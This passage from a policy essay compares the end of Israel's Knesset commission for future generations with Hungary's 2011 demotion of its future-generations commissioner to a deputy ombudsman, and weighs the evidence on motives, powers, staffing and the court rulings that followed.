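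The October 2006 debate fits the second pattern better. The leading critics said they had barely noticed the commission's work, and they acted as the term ran out. The fuller argument about unelected advisers came in 2010, partly from people who had never dealt with Shoham as commissioner. Levin entered the Knesset in 2009, and Michaeli said what he knew of the commission came from the press. Shoham's conduct towards them therefore cannot have caused their objection, which may still have been right in principle.

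There is some evidence for interference in 2006 as well. Shoham told the committee that his positions had not always suited coalition chairs, especially when he demanded a multi-year budget and asked the government to think ahead in its annual package of economic legislation. The man trying to abolish the post was the coalition chair, and getting budgets through parliament is a large part of that job. Itzik also said she was choosing her words carefully because a Speaker should not quarrel publicly with employees, so some of the real objections may be missing from the minutes.

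Members of that Knesset were wary of outside judgement of their own behaviour as well as of their bills, which the commissioner assessed. The Jewish Virtual Library records that the House Committee rejected a recommendation to appoint an ethics adviser, after which members of the public committee that had proposed one refused to attend further meetings.

The commission's weak support explains the timing and method of its end better than interference does. Interference may explain why a few influential people wanted the office gone, but not why it was so easy to end. With the same powers and a few determined defenders in the Knesset, the commission could at least have forced the Speaker to explain publicly why she was not filling the post.

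Rankings of such offices do not settle the question. *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024) summarises an earlier comparison by von Knebel that scored nine institutions from 0 to 5 and gave Israel's 1.5. Longevity was one of von Knebel's seven criteria, so part of the low score is due to the office closing early. The comparison also could not identify the specific changes each office had achieved, which would help to show whether Knesset members resented the commission's influence or hardly noticed it.

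### Changes of government and public participation

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2018), link the dissolution of such offices to changes of government. Shoham said in 2010 that the attack in his own case began when the government, the prime minister and the Speaker changed. The timing fits, since Itzik was Speaker for only about half a year before the term ran out.

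However, the political break was smaller than it looks from the dates. Ariel Sharon had founded Kadima, and the new prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had been his deputy. Yitzhaki already knew Shoham from his time in the prime minister's office. The change of Knesset Speaker mattered more, because the new Speaker inherited both the power to appoint a commissioner and a predecessor's unfinished experiment.

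In *Can Democracy Safeguard the Future?* (2021), the political scientist Graham Smith argues that bodies set up to counter short-term politics are themselves vulnerable to it. In Israel, for example, closing the commission saved money and inconvenience at once, while any harm would come later and be hard to trace to the closure. The unborn people it served could not object. Smith proposes involving the public in the work of such offices, so that citizens help decide what protecting the future means and the offices do not depend only on politicians' goodwill.

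The Israeli commission had planned something that looked similar. Its brochure promised a public council of scientists, intellectuals, clergy and other public figures who would help shape its policy, with subcommittees of experts for each subject. But these were prominent people, and in 2006 Shoham likewise said that much of his support came from universities and that the commission brought academics' views into the Knesset. The academics made its opinions better informed but had little power to put pressure on a Speaker.

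Averchenkova and colleagues recommend wider networks in politics, the media and civil society as well as government, and think visible champions and successful examples can gradually build support. The commission had only one five-year term to do this, and it did much of its most effective work in private negotiations. Shoham could not easily take public credit for a concession a committee chair made quietly, so the people who might have valued his work had little chance to hear about it.

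The 2010 debate also showed a drawback of public participation. Levin had rejected the compromise from the environmental groups and students partly because of its public council. Public backing might have made the office harder to close, but it would also have given a commissioner's advice more weight in an argument with elected members. Citizens chosen by lot, or a public consultation such as the one Wales held before passing its own law, might have seemed less like a rival elite than a council of experts would have, but Levin's objection would have applied to ordinary citizens too.

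## The Hungarian government's case for a single ombudsman

Whereas the Knesset left its post vacant, Hungary's parliament made the commissioner for future generations a deputy to the general ombudsman, through a new constitution and then a statute. Supporters argued that one office with one head would protect rights more consistently than four separate offices. They could also point out that the new constitution mentioned future generations, which the old one had not.

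### How the merger worked in law

The Hungarian Parliament had set up Fülöp's post for a "separate commissioner" to protect the right to a healthy environment. The constitution of the time included that right but did not mention the interests of future generations (Krajnyák 2023, *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*).

In the 2010 election, the alliance of Fidesz and the smaller KDNP won two-thirds of the seats, enough to write a constitution without other parties. Parliament adopted the new constitution, the Fundamental Law, on 18 April 2011 with the ruling coalition's votes, according to *Hungary* (2011) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Article 30 of the Fundamental Law provided for the single Commissioner and the deputies, and Act CXI of 2011 supplied the detailed rules. Both laws took effect on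 the same day.

| Commissioner until the end of 2011 | Arrangement from 1 January 2012 |
|---|---|
| Civil rights (Máté Szabó) | Commissioner for Fundamental Rights (Szabó) |
| National and ethnic minorities (Ernő Kállai) | Deputy Commissioner (Kállai) |
| Future generations (Sándor Fülöp) | Deputy Commissioner (Fülöp) |
| Data protection and freedom of information | A separate authority outside the ombudsman's office |

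Section 45 of the Act automatically made the two serving specialists deputies. Fülöp therefore lost the post parliament had elected him to, and he resigned as deputy in 2012. The same section made the new Commissioner, whose post had grown through the merger, the legal successor of the old ones. Fülöp had asked the Constitutional Court to review the end of the separate offices, and the Commissioner inherited the decision on whether to continue that case. Krajnyák reports that the Commissioner did not intend to continue it, and the court rejected the motion in June 2012.

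A ministry's consultation draft, the Hungarian Government's *2011. évi … törvény az alapvető jogok biztosáról* (2011), placed the deputies well below the Commissioner. The government had not yet discussed the text, so it was not official policy. Under the draft, the Commissioner would nominate the deputies for parliament to elect, and would have all an employer's powers over them except appointment and removal. He would receive a minister's pay, and they would receive a state secretary's. Only the Commissioner would be guaranteed independence and freedom from instructions. The deputy for future generations could inform him, warn him, help with his inquiries and propose that he act.

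The final arrangement kept this hierarchy. In the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *Report on the Activities of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary* (2013), Máté Szabó described the deputies as professional advisers "with no independent investigative powers".

### The reasons for having one head

The preamble to the Hungarian Parliament's *2011. évi CXI. törvény az alapvető jogok biztosáról* (2011) gives the purpose as effective, consistent and complete protection of fundamental rights. The office's chapter in the Hungarian Parliament's 2012 budget, signed by Szabó and the economy minister, György Matolcsy, cites international trends and fifteen years of experience with ombudsmen. They expected the unified system to be better at correcting weaknesses in the state's own checks and to give parliament an effective means of scrutiny.

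Neither text gives an example of the four commissioners obstructing each other's work. Krajnyák found that the explanatory memorandum to Article 30 also does not explain why Hungary needed such a large change. She takes the fuller argument from legal scholars, who feared that if more ombudsmen interpreted the same rights, they might reach different conclusions and come into serious conflict.

In 2012, for example, Szabó's office investigated several problems around Szentgotthárd, a town on Hungary's western border: pollution across the frontier, the situation of the Slovenian minority, the land between a nature reserve and an industrial area, and a home for almost 800 people with mental illness or social needs. Under the old system, these could have involved three commissioners, each with his own priorities. A single office could look at the whole place and send the authorities one set of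 recommendations.

A single head also gives parliament one person to question about the work. But a small subject may get little attention inside a large office. Csöbör (2011), a member of the governing party, Fidesz, recognized this risk and proposed that the Commissioner's annual report include a separate chapter on areas needing special attention, including future generations.

The general ombudsman's remit grew at the same time. Szabó's office would collect statistics on violations of rights and help prepare national reports under international treaties. Another amendment gave him access to certain plans and policies so that he could protect future generations. Krajnyák notes that the old commissioner for future generations already had a duty to comment on long-term plans, which the new law moved to the general ombudsman rather than the deputy. She thinks this makes some sense because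 sustainable development also involves fairness among people alive today.

Fülöp had argued against the merger while the Fundamental Law was still a draft. He said that environmental cases draw on transport, energy, land use and rural development as well as law, and that an ombudsman inside a hierarchy could not analyse them properly. His argument and the scholars' are both plausible. Szentgotthárd needed coordination, but parliament could have required the commissioners to hold joint inquiries without putting one above the others. The case for a hierarchy depends on how often the commissioners would have disagreed, which the official reasons did not cover.

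### Máté Szabó's view

Szabó, who headed the new system, defended it by citing surveys that the polling company Szonda Ipsos had carried out for his institution in 1998, 2008 and 2012 with the same questionnaire. He wrote that by the end of 2012 the ombudsman was the most popular and most trusted institution in the survey, ahead of the Constitutional Court and the political parties. He credited both the new rules and his staff's work. But a poll about ombudsmen in general, taken within a year of the change, cannot show that the merger caused the improvement. It also did not measure how well future generations were protected.

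Szabó gained authority from the merger, so he was not a neutral witness, but he did not simply repeat the government's views. In the same report he complained about the declining quality of parliament's lawmaking and about "ill-conceived" attempts to solve the economic crisis.

In November 2011, after the Act had passed, parliament's Sustainable Development Committee discussed the change. According to the parliamentary minutes, one speaker treated the argument over the structure as closed, but said the law did not settle exactly how a deputy and the new Commissioner would carry on the work of the independent commissioners. Parliament had therefore decided who would be in charge before working out how the office would protect future generations.

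### What the Venice Commission accepted and asked for

The Venice Commission (2011) assessed the Fundamental Law before Act CXI existed. Its opinion therefore supports, at most, the idea of a single ombudsman, and does not show approval of the powers that the Act gave or withheld.

The Commission accepted that states have wide discretion in arranging such institutions, and that one ombudsman or several might suit a country at different stages of its democratic development. In a footnote it quoted its 2007 advice to Kazakhstan, where it had preferred a specialist deputy or department inside the national ombudsman's office because the specialist would benefit from the general ombudsman's status and the link could strengthen both. Hungary's parliament elected deputies nominated by the Commissioner, which was also one of the methods the Commission had recommended to Kazakhstan.

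However, the advice to Kazakhstan concerned an institution that was still establishing itself. Hungary had had parliamentary commissioners since 1995 and was ending separate offices that already worked. A specialist without an office may gain from the support of a respected one, but a specialist who already has an office gives up independence to get that support.

The Venice Commission also set conditions, asking Hungary not to lower existing protection for national minorities, personal data and access to public information. It did not include future generations in this list. It wanted to be sure that having fewer independent institutions would not weaken checks and balances, and it warned against using the transitional rules to end the terms of people who had taken office under the old constitution. Section 45 was only partly consistent with this warning, because Fülöp stayed in office but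 at a lower rank.

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2024), a human rights organisation, reports that the Commissioner's office absorbed the Independent Police Complaints Board in January 2020 and the Equal Treatment Authority a year later, neither after meaningful public consultation. The Committee regarded the Equal Treatment Authority as one of the few bodies still willing to rule against the state in politically sensitive cases. The Venice Commission criticised that merger and assessed the legislation in its *Opinion on the amendments to the Act on Equal Treatment* (2021). These later mergers do not prove what the government intended in 2011, but they show that it could reuse the argument for a unified office against bodies with very different work.

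### Whether a single ombudsman is normal in Europe

A single ombudsman was not unusual, but European practice did not require one. Spain has one national ombudsman with two deputies, while Sweden's parliament elects four ombudsmen and Poland has a separate ombudsman for children alongside its general one.

In its report for 2011, the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights called Hungary's old system of data protection, which relied on an ombudsman, exceptional in Europe. The reform moved data protection supervision to a separate authority to make it independent, but placed two other specialist ombudsmen under a chief ombudsman.

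Offices for future generations also differ in whether they stand alone. Krajnyák describes how Canada's environment commissioner works inside the Office of the Auditor General, while New Zealand's parliamentary commissioner for the environment and Wales's commissioner for future generations have separate offices. Canada's arrangement shows that a specialist can work inside a larger institution, but the commissioner mainly audits whether government departments meet their targets, which is similar to the parent office's own work.

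Hungary soon loosened the hierarchy. Csink writes in *Az ombudsman* that the deputies have played a growing part since 2013, and describes the practice as "independence in unity". This suggests that a strict hierarchy may not have worked as well as its supporters expected.

### Whether the merger saved money

The office's budget chapter for 2012 allotted 1,200.9 million forints and 139 posts to the Commissioner, the two deputies and their staff. It contained no claim that replacing several offices with one would save money, and it gave no total for 2011 to compare these figures with.

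Data protection gives a rough idea of what separation costs. The data commissioner had 49 staff, and his share of the old office's 2011 budget was 362.4 million forints. According to the Hungarian Parliament's budget papers, the new authority received 59 posts and 402.4 million forints, about 11 per cent more money, partly because it needed its own finance, organisation and maintenance staff.

This supports the general idea that separate bodies cost more, but it is weak evidence about the commissioner for future generations, who already shared one office and one budget with the other three commissioners. That is why officials had to calculate the data commissioner's share. Merging the remaining posts could save some duplicated work and perhaps part of two senior salaries, but there were no separate finance departments to close. The single ombudsman also received new tasks, so even a smaller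 total budget would not by itself have shown that the merger made the old work cheaper.

### What the constitution protects

The government's strongest point is the text of the Fundamental Law, whose preamble commits Hungarians to protecting their descendants' living conditions by using resources prudently. Article P makes farmland, forests, water, biodiversity, native species and cultural assets part of the nation's common heritage, which the state and everyone else must preserve for future generations. Article 38 requires the managers of national assets to consider future generations' needs. Krajnyák also links Article 36's limit on government debt to this aim, because the explanatory memorandum presents the limit as a way to avoid an intolerable burden on later generations.

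Fülöp had asked for future generations to appear in the preamble and alongside the right to a healthy environment. Krajnyák considers this part of Fülöp's advice a success. The drafters did not adopt his proposals to name the principles of precaution and prevention or to rule out any reduction in the existing level of environmental protection.

The Constitutional Court has enforced Article P. In 2017 it held that selling land in the Natura 2000 network of protected areas, without a law to guarantee the land's preservation, violated the article. In 2018 it stopped a law that would have allowed unlimited drilling of wells into groundwater. The right to a healthy environment in the old constitution had also supported environmental rulings, but Article P gave the judges a more specific duty to apply.

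The Venice Commission thought duties such as those in Article P of the constitution were vague and advised Hungary to spell out their legal consequences. It objected more strongly to Article 37, which let the Constitutional Court review budget and tax laws only on a short list of grounds while public debt exceeded half of national output. The grounds included human dignity, personal data and freedom of religion, but not the interests of future generations, so the court could not strike down a budget for putting costs on people not yet born.

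The protection of the office itself is narrower. Article 30 protects the deputy post better than the old commissioner's title was protected, because parliament cannot abolish the post without amending the constitution. Parliament also elects the deputy by a two-thirds majority. But the constitution leaves the detailed rules, including what the deputy may do alone, to a separate Act. The bill that the government submitted to the Hungarian Parliament (2011) listed only sections 47 and 49 as needing the votes of two-thirds of the members present. The deputy's tasks are in a different section, so an ordinary majority could apparently change them without amending the constitution.

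Even the constitutional protection depends on who controls parliament. The ruling coalition had passed the Fundamental Law with its own votes, and parliament amended it three times in 2012, the first year it was in force. The two-thirds rule did little to restrain a government that already held two-thirds of the seats.

The Constitutional Court can apply Article P only if someone brings a case. Although the constitution now included more about future generations, fewer people could take a law to court on their behalf. Fülöp had been able to go to the court himself, but a deputy has to propose that the Commissioner do so. Members of the public also lost the right to ask the court to review a law that did not affect them directly.

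## The view that Hungary's office was cut down because it got in the way

Critics of the merger think the government wanted Fülöp to lose his right to go to court. They say he had unusual powers and used them well enough to annoy ministries, mayors and developers, and that the government, which could rewrite the constitution on its own, then demoted him and weakened other bodies that might have slowed it down. There is fairly good evidence that the office was effective, at least in local disputes, but much less evidence about the government's motives.

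### What the commissioner could do

Most of Fülöp's powers came from a 2007 amendment that added sections 27/A to 27/H to the Hungarian Parliament's *Act LIX of 1993 on the Parliamentary Commissioner for Civil Rights (Ombudsman)* (1993). He also had the general ombudsman's powers.

| Power | What others had to do | Binding or suspensive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate complaints from anyone, or open an inquiry himself (sections 16 and 27/B) | Reply to his recommendations within 30 days | None |
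| Demand information, read files and enter sites where irreversible damage threatened (27/H) | Cooperate, even if the files held business or state secrets | Binding, because a Budapest court could order cooperation within eight days, without appeal |
| Call on a polluter to stop and repair the damage (27/C) | Reply within 30 days, or five if he asked | None until he went to court, which could ban the activity |
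| Ask an authority to suspend a decision that it was enforcing before any appeal (27/E) | Nothing stated | None |
| Demand a review of a final decision (27/F) | Carry out the review and decide within 30 days | The review was compulsory, but its result was open |
| Join lawsuits over environmental decisions, or claim damages that the managers of state property had failed to claim (27/B) | Answer in court | The judge decided |
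| Comment on bills and on local development plans (27/B) | Nothing stated | None |
| Petition the Constitutional Court (22) | Nothing until the court ruled | The court could annul a law |

Under the statute, Fülöp could therefore only ask for a suspension, and an authority or a judge decided whether to grant it. Some descriptions suggest that he could suspend decisions himself. His own office's *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010) lists suspending administrative decisions among the office's measures. Fodor, drawing on an earlier comparison, wrote that Fülöp could veto actions.

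The compulsory review was probably his strongest tool, because officials could ignore his advice but not a review he had started. If an inspectorate issued a final permit for a factory, and Fülöp thought the permit was unlawful and threatened serious damage, he could make the body above the inspectorate look at it again, provided no court had already reviewed it. That body had thirty days. If it disagreed with him or missed the deadline, he had another thirty days to challenge the permit in court, and he could ask for work to stop in the meantime.

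Tóth Ambrusné (2010), a legal adviser in Fülöp's office, argued in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* that these powers went further than those of the other three commissioners. She explained that the official reason was that slow or unlawful environmental decisions could cause irreversible damage.

Fülöp did not often go to court. By the middle of 2010 his office had joined three administrative lawsuits and one civil lawsuit, and had started one of its own. Krajnyák reports that he seldom used his powers to sue polluters because suing meant taking over part of the environmental authorities' work, which might have compromised his independence from the government. Fülöp credited most of the office's results to persuasion and to a network of civic groups, councils and businesses.

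### Staff and caseload

The office began working at full strength in December 2008 with 35 people. Tóth Ambrusné counted 19 lawyers among them, along with two economists, two biologists, an engineer, a climate specialist and a doctor. Parliament gave the office 266.8 million forints for 2009 and 259.2 million for 2010.

By the end of 2009 the office had received 422 complaints, according to its own report, fewer than the 600 mentioned in the interview by Johnson and Asquith. It had opened 271 investigations and finished 97 of them. It issued a formal statement in 37 cases and found a violation of constitutional rights in 26. Tóth Ambrusné admitted to a substantial backlog, which she attributed to the office having to train staff and set up procedures while handling cases.

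Most complaints concerned town plans and noise, so the office's usual opponents were local councils. On legislation, it received 119 government proposals, took part in 81 consultations and suggested 17 new laws or amendments of its own. It also used publicity to pressure authorities that might otherwise have ignored its recommendations. The press mentioned it in 353 articles during this period.

Twenty-six findings in about a year and a half would not have caused trouble across the whole Hungarian state, but a few of the cases involved ministries or large investments.

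### Three disputes

The Ministry of Defence planned to build a radar station on Tubes, a hill above Pécs, a city of 160,000 people. The site lay in a zone protecting part of the city's drinking water. The city and a civic group sued the ministry, and Fülöp's office supported them with four long letters of legal argument. The Budapest Metropolitan Court held that a special military law overrode the rules protecting water. The office then asked the Supreme Court for an extraordinary review, and the Supreme Court annulled the building permit. The defence minister later declared that the ministry would not build the station on Tubes.

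This was the office's clearest success against the central government. The city and the campaigners deserve much of the credit, since they brought the lawsuit. Still, a ministry that lost a military project after a parliamentary commissioner intervened would have had good reason to find him troublesome.

The second dispute was over a 50-megawatt straw-burning power plant planned at Szerencs. In his interview with Johnson and Asquith, Fülöp said the operator would have to bring in fuel from up to 80 kilometres away, which meant 200 round trips by large trucks every day. The plant would also stand close to the Tokaj vineyards, a World Heritage Site. Fülöp's office recommended that the authorities reverse their approval, but they refused. He took the case to court and lost, and it then went to the Supreme Court.

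By 2010 the investor's financial backers seemed to have abandoned the plan because of the long local conflict. The culture ministry had also begun drafting a World Heritage Act, which Hungary had failed to produce in more than twenty years, and had involved Fülöp's staff. The office lost the legal argument but may have gained most of what it wanted. Investors would have noticed this kind of influence, even though it is hard to measure.

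The third dispute was about whether Fülöp had the authority to intervene. The state's holding company wanted to change how public water and sewage systems were managed. People who complained to the office doubted that the change was necessary and worried about the safety of drinking water. Fülöp asked the National Council of Property Management to suspend its decision until he had finished investigating, and was told that the matter was outside his authority. He replied that water was part of the country's natural heritage and that future generations depended on its protection. CONVERGE, a research project on sustainability, later listed the rejection of plans to privatise water utilities among the office's activities.

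He also lost some disputes outright. The council at Páty, near Budapest, approved a golf course, a hotel and up to 1,600 homes, and rejected his finding that the plan broke the law on building around the capital. His objections to the 2010 state budget changed nothing. Parliament relaxed the duty to pump used thermal water back underground, even though its environment committee unanimously supported Fülöp and the President of the Republic vetoed the bill.

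CONVERGE concluded that the office investigated many cases but had limited influence on legislation. This finding weakens the idea that the office seriously obstructed the government's programme. The office could delay a permit or embarrass a ministry, but a government with a large majority could work around it.

### What the insiders said

Fodor interviewed three people from the Hungarian side in 2013, when the independent office no longer existed. János Zlinszky, who had directed its strategy and research department, told her that the system worked and had been "a thorn in the side of the authority". He admitted that an office might also close because it worked badly or had no purpose, but did not think this was why his had closed. He thought nobody had ever shown that the office was wrong in a case.

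Fülöp described a different kind of friction. The lawyers and scientists on his staff argued over each problem together, while the officials they dealt with followed fixed procedures. He said officials could sense that "we are aliens, we speak a different language". This explains why the office tired people in other institutions, but it does not show that ministers decided to get rid of it for that reason.

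Benedek Jávor, who led the campaign to create the post, expected conflict from the start. He told Fodor that such an institution was never convenient, and compared its work to the long struggle against slavery, which also involved many defeats.

These accounts are valuable because few other people saw the work from inside, but all three men had a stake in the office's reputation. Fodor acknowledged that her interviews had this problem. She also noticed that people from the institutions sometimes treated closure as a sign that their office had been effective. That reasoning is risky because it would count any closed office as a success. Zlinszky did not name any minister, official or case that led to the merger.

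Tóth Ambrusné provides more specific evidence from 2010, before the office ended, so her account was not written to explain why it did. She wrote that developers and councils usually questioned Fülöp's competence when he investigated a large investment. Ministries sometimes sent him draft laws too late for a useful reply, or did not consult him at all. The statute also gave him a role in forming Hungary's position in EU negotiations, but the government never sent him the documents he needed.

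### Which government had he obstructed?

Most of this friction arose under a different government from the one that demoted Fülöp. Socialist-led governments ran Hungary until Fidesz took power in May 2010. The disputes over the Tubes radar, the Szerencs plant and the 2010 budget had all begun by then, and Tóth Ambrusné was writing about ministries under the Socialists. The new government might have enjoyed some of Fülöp's criticism of its predecessors.

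Fidesz had helped to create the office. Tóth Ambrusné reports that the campaigners won over Fidesz, the main opposition party in 2007, by stressing that the new commissioner would have strong powers to investigate state authorities. The campaigners announced the agreement at a press conference immediately after the party talks, which made it embarrassing for anyone to withdraw. Parliament approved the post almost unanimously, and the final text kept about 85 per cent of the powers the campaigners had proposed.

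This gives Fidesz a plausible motive for what the critics allege. An official who can search ministries' files is useful to a party in opposition but becomes a problem once that party runs the ministries. Fidesz could have changed its mind for this reason regardless of how Fülöp did his job.

Fülöp had little time to provoke the new government. Krajnyák dates his objection to the plans for a single ombudsman to 2010, so the idea was already under discussion in the government's first year. That October, a reservoir of toxic red sludge burst in western Hungary. Fülöp told Johnson and Asquith that his office would look for the faults in the system that had made the disaster possible. That inquiry could have become awkward for the authorities, but the available accounts do not link it to the merger.

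Complaints from local politicians may also have contributed to the office being cut down. Councils were its most frequent opponents, and their members belonged to national parties, so mayors' complaints could have reached national politicians. However, none of the insiders described such a complaint.

### The other checks that changed

The critics' argument is stronger when they look beyond the environment. In October 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax of 98 per cent on large severance payments to public employees. Parliament responded the following month by preventing the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws, and the Fundamental Law kept that restriction. The Fiscal Council, an independent body that had criticised the government's budget, lost its staff and original members around the end of the year.

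Parliament also lowered the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. In November 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that this sudden change broke EU law against age discrimination. Some senior office-holders lost their posts directly.

| Post and holder | Term due to end | Post ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| President of the Supreme Court, András Baka | June 2015 | End of 2011 | The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Hungary in 2016 |
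| Data protection commissioner, András Jóri | September 2014 | End of 2011 | The EU Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in 2014 |
| Commissioner for future generations, Sándor Fülöp | May 2014 | End of 2011 | He became a deputy, and the Constitutional Court rejected his motion in 2012 |

The three men had different jobs, but each had a fixed term that the new legal order cut short. It would be a considerable coincidence if separate administrative reasons required all three changes on the same day. Supporters of the changes can reply that a new constitution takes effect on one day and that Hungary was reorganising many institutions at once. But the government could still have let the three men finish their terms.

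### The data protection ruling

Jóri's case is the best comparison with Fülöp's. Both were specialist commissioners elected in 2008 for six years, and both lost their posts through the same reform. Fülöp's work went to the general ombudsman, but Jóri's went to the new data protection authority, under a new head.

Hungary could have let Jóri lead the new authority until 2014, so the wish to bring the ombudsmen together cannot explain why he had to leave early.

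The European Commission took Hungary to the EU Court of Justice in case C-288/12, decided on 8 April 2014. An EU directive required national data protection authorities to act with complete independence. The court accepted that a state could change the kind of authority it had, but held that this did not justify forcing the supervisor out before his term ended. It reasoned that if governments could do this, supervisors might comply with politicians' wishes in advance to keep their jobs.

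The same reasoning would apply to an environmental commissioner, since someone who investigates ministries has as much cause to fear early dismissal as someone who protects personal data. But no comparable EU law protected Fülöp. Although Tóth Ambrusné estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of Hungary's environmental legislation came from the EU, those rules did not require an independent commissioner for the environment or for future generations.

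Under section 15 of the 1993 Act, parliament could remove him only for a few reasons, such as a serious failure to do his job or a criminal conviction, and only if two-thirds of its members agreed. This would have protected him from a government that disliked one of his reports, but not from parliament abolishing the post and creating a lower-ranking one, which required no accusation against him.

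Fülöp could also appeal to earlier rulings of the Constitutional Court, which had held in 1994 that the state must not let the environment deteriorate. His office derived from this a rule against lowering existing environmental protection, and he argued that ending the separate office broke that rule. His successor chose not to pursue the motion, so the court never fully ruled on this argument. A ruling in Fülöp's favor might have given the office some of the protection that Jóri had from the directive.

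EU protection was also limited. The judgment that Hungary had broken the law came more than two years after Jóri had left, too late to save his office, and he did not get his post back. The ruling may still discourage other governments from similar breaches.

### Target or part of a general reform?

The way the offices worked gives some support to the government's argument that the merger tidied up the system. The general ombudsman handled environmental complaints until 2008, when they passed to Fülöp's new office, according to that year's report by the Parliamentary Commissioner for Civil Rights. The merger therefore partly restored an arrangement that Hungary had only recently given up. Even in 2007, one party had resisted the cost of another state institution, and the others won its support by abolishing the general ombudsman's deputy post to make room for Fülöp.

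The legal scholars' worry about conflicting ombudsmen also had some basis. In January 2009, Budapest restricted private car use during a smog alert, which Zlinszky later described to Fodor as a clash between the right to a healthy environment and the right to property. Two commissioners might have given drivers opposite answers.

However, section 2 of the 1993 Act already dealt with most overlaps. It barred the general ombudsman from handling cases that belonged to a special ombudsman, so two commissioners could not normally rule on the same complaint. Fülöp's office also consulted the others when responsibility was unclear. The law left some room for disagreement about principles, but that was a weak reason to end a six-year term in its fourth year.

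The treatment of the other commissioners is evidence against the idea that the government aimed the reform at Fülöp. Kállai, who dealt with minorities, became a deputy in the same way, although he had not opposed power plants or radar stations. The government also offered Fülöp a place in the new system, an offer it did not make to everyone whose term it cut short. In AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, the Commissioner's office maintains that its main approach has not changed since Fülöp's time. The constitution also mentions future generations, which a government determined to silence the subject could have left out.

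CONVERGE reported that Fülöp went from an office of about 40 people to a staff of four, which gives the critics more specific support. Some of the others may have continued similar work elsewhere in the merged institution, so the drop does not necessarily show how much environmental work stopped.

The second detail is harder to explain as tidying. Krajnyák found that the powers to take polluters to court did not pass to the new Commissioner, although the right to petition the Constitutional Court did. A merger could have given both to the person in charge. The best innocent explanation is that Fülöp had rarely sued polluters and that such lawsuits resembled the work of an environmental authority, so legislators might have thought the power was little used and belonged elsewhere. They might also have been glad to remove a threat to investors.

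Fülöp's office was most likely one of several that the government wanted to control more closely, and not the main reason for the reform. Its record under the previous government would have shown Fidesz what an independent commissioner could do. But there is no sign that any single case was decisive, and the reform might well have gone ahead if Fülöp had been much less outspoken. The critics would then be right that Hungary lost a check on power, but probably wrong if they mean that the government singled him out.

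The evidence of retaliation is stronger in Baka's case. The European Court of Human Rights noted that the proposals to end his term came after he had publicly criticised the government's judicial reforms. Members of the governing side had earlier given assurances that the new constitution would not be used to end his term. From this sequence, the court concluded that his criticism had probably led to his removal. Fülöp's known criticism of the merger came when the plan already existed, so it cannot have been the original cause.

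Drafts of the 2011 law could help settle the question, especially if they showed who removed the powers against polluters and what reason they gave. Letters from ministries or investors asking for a weaker commissioner would support the critics. Documents showing that officials had compared several ways of merging the offices, and had practical reasons for not waiting until the commissioners' terms ended, would support the government.

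Researchers could also check whether the new Commissioner continued each case still open at the end of 2011. If he dropped investigations of ministries and large investments more often than complaints about noisy neighbours, that would suggest political pressure, although having fewer experts for the larger cases could also explain it. Similar rates for both kinds would suggest that the merged office had simply taken over the work.

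## What the Hungarian deputy post kept and lost after 2012

The deputy post created by the merger has now lasted about four times as long as the independent commissioner's office did. In the merger, the post lost the power to act against polluters and, at least at first, most of its staff. The deputy can still speak publicly and has a say on new laws. He has also helped to win several rulings at the Constitutional Court, although he needs the Commissioner he serves under to take a case there.

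### Powers and resources before and after

| | Commissioner (2008–2011) | Deputy (from 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | Opened them after a complaint or on his own initiative | Proposes them to the Commissioner and takes part |
| Constitutional Court | Petitioned it himself | Asks the Commissioner to petition, or sends opinions on other people's cases |
| Polluters | Could tell them to stop, and sue them | No power, and the Commissioner did not inherit it |
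| Long-term plans | Had a duty to comment | The Commissioner has the duty |
| New laws | Could propose them | Can propose them |
| Staff | 35 in December 2008, later about 40 | 4 in early 2012, growing since according to Krajnyák |
| Budget | 259.2 million forints in 2010 | No separate sum in the 2012 budget, which gave the whole ombudsman's office 1,200.9 million |
| Yearly report in English | 45-page summary for 2010 | 11 pages of the joint report for 2012 |

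CONVERGE's count of four staff describes the first months of the new system. An order of 6 January 2012 gave the deputies a secretariat, and Krajnyák writes that the number of employees has grown, though she gives no figure, so four was probably the low point. Even so, four people could not have handled the caseload of Fülöp's old office.

The post is also harder to monitor without its own budget. When parliament gave Fülöp 7.6 million forints less for 2010 than for 2009, anyone could find the cut in the published figures. A similar cut inside the merged office might not appear anywhere.

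The number of published pages dropped partly because the deputy resigned in the middle of 2012. Other chapters of the joint report also covered environmental problems such as waste. But Fülöp's full report on 2010, in Hungarian, ran to 350 pages, and a single chapter in someone else's report cannot hold that much detail about individual cases.

### What the deputy can do alone

Krajnyák lists eight tasks that the 2011 Act gives the deputy, several of which he can carry out without anyone's agreement. The deputy can warn public bodies and the public when something threatens the rights of a large group, especially future generations. He can propose new laws or amendments, monitor the national strategy on sustainable development, and present Hungary's model abroad. He must also keep the Commissioner informed.

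The deputy has to persuade the Commissioner to open an inquiry or petition the Constitutional Court. He also needs the Commissioner to bring a case to the Curia, Hungary's supreme court, which can annul local councils' decrees. In a 2019 case, the Commissioner, at the deputy's request, challenged the building decree of a town near Lake Balaton, and the Curia annulled the disputed provisions.

If a factory polluted a stream, Fülöp could tell it to stop and, if it refused, ask a court to ban the activity and order a clean-up. The deputy can alert the authorities and the press, and ask the Commissioner to investigate. If the Commissioner agrees, his office can examine how the authorities behaved and make recommendations, but nobody there has Fülöp's power to sue the factory.

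Krajnyák considers this one of the old commissioner's strongest powers. Its loss is odd because the new constitution, which took effect on the same day, requires anyone who damages the environment to restore it or pay for the restoration. She finds it unclear whether "anyone" includes companies and the state, and an official who could take polluters to court might have obtained an answer.

Fülöp rarely sued, so losing the power to sue affected the office's daily work less than it appears from the table. But a company may treat a letter differently when the sender could sue, and the deputy no longer can.

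Parliament widened the deputies' powers in 2013, which Krajnyák sees as part of a trend towards giving them more independence within the single office. Parliament did not restore the right to sue or to petition the Constitutional Court directly.

### Who has held the post

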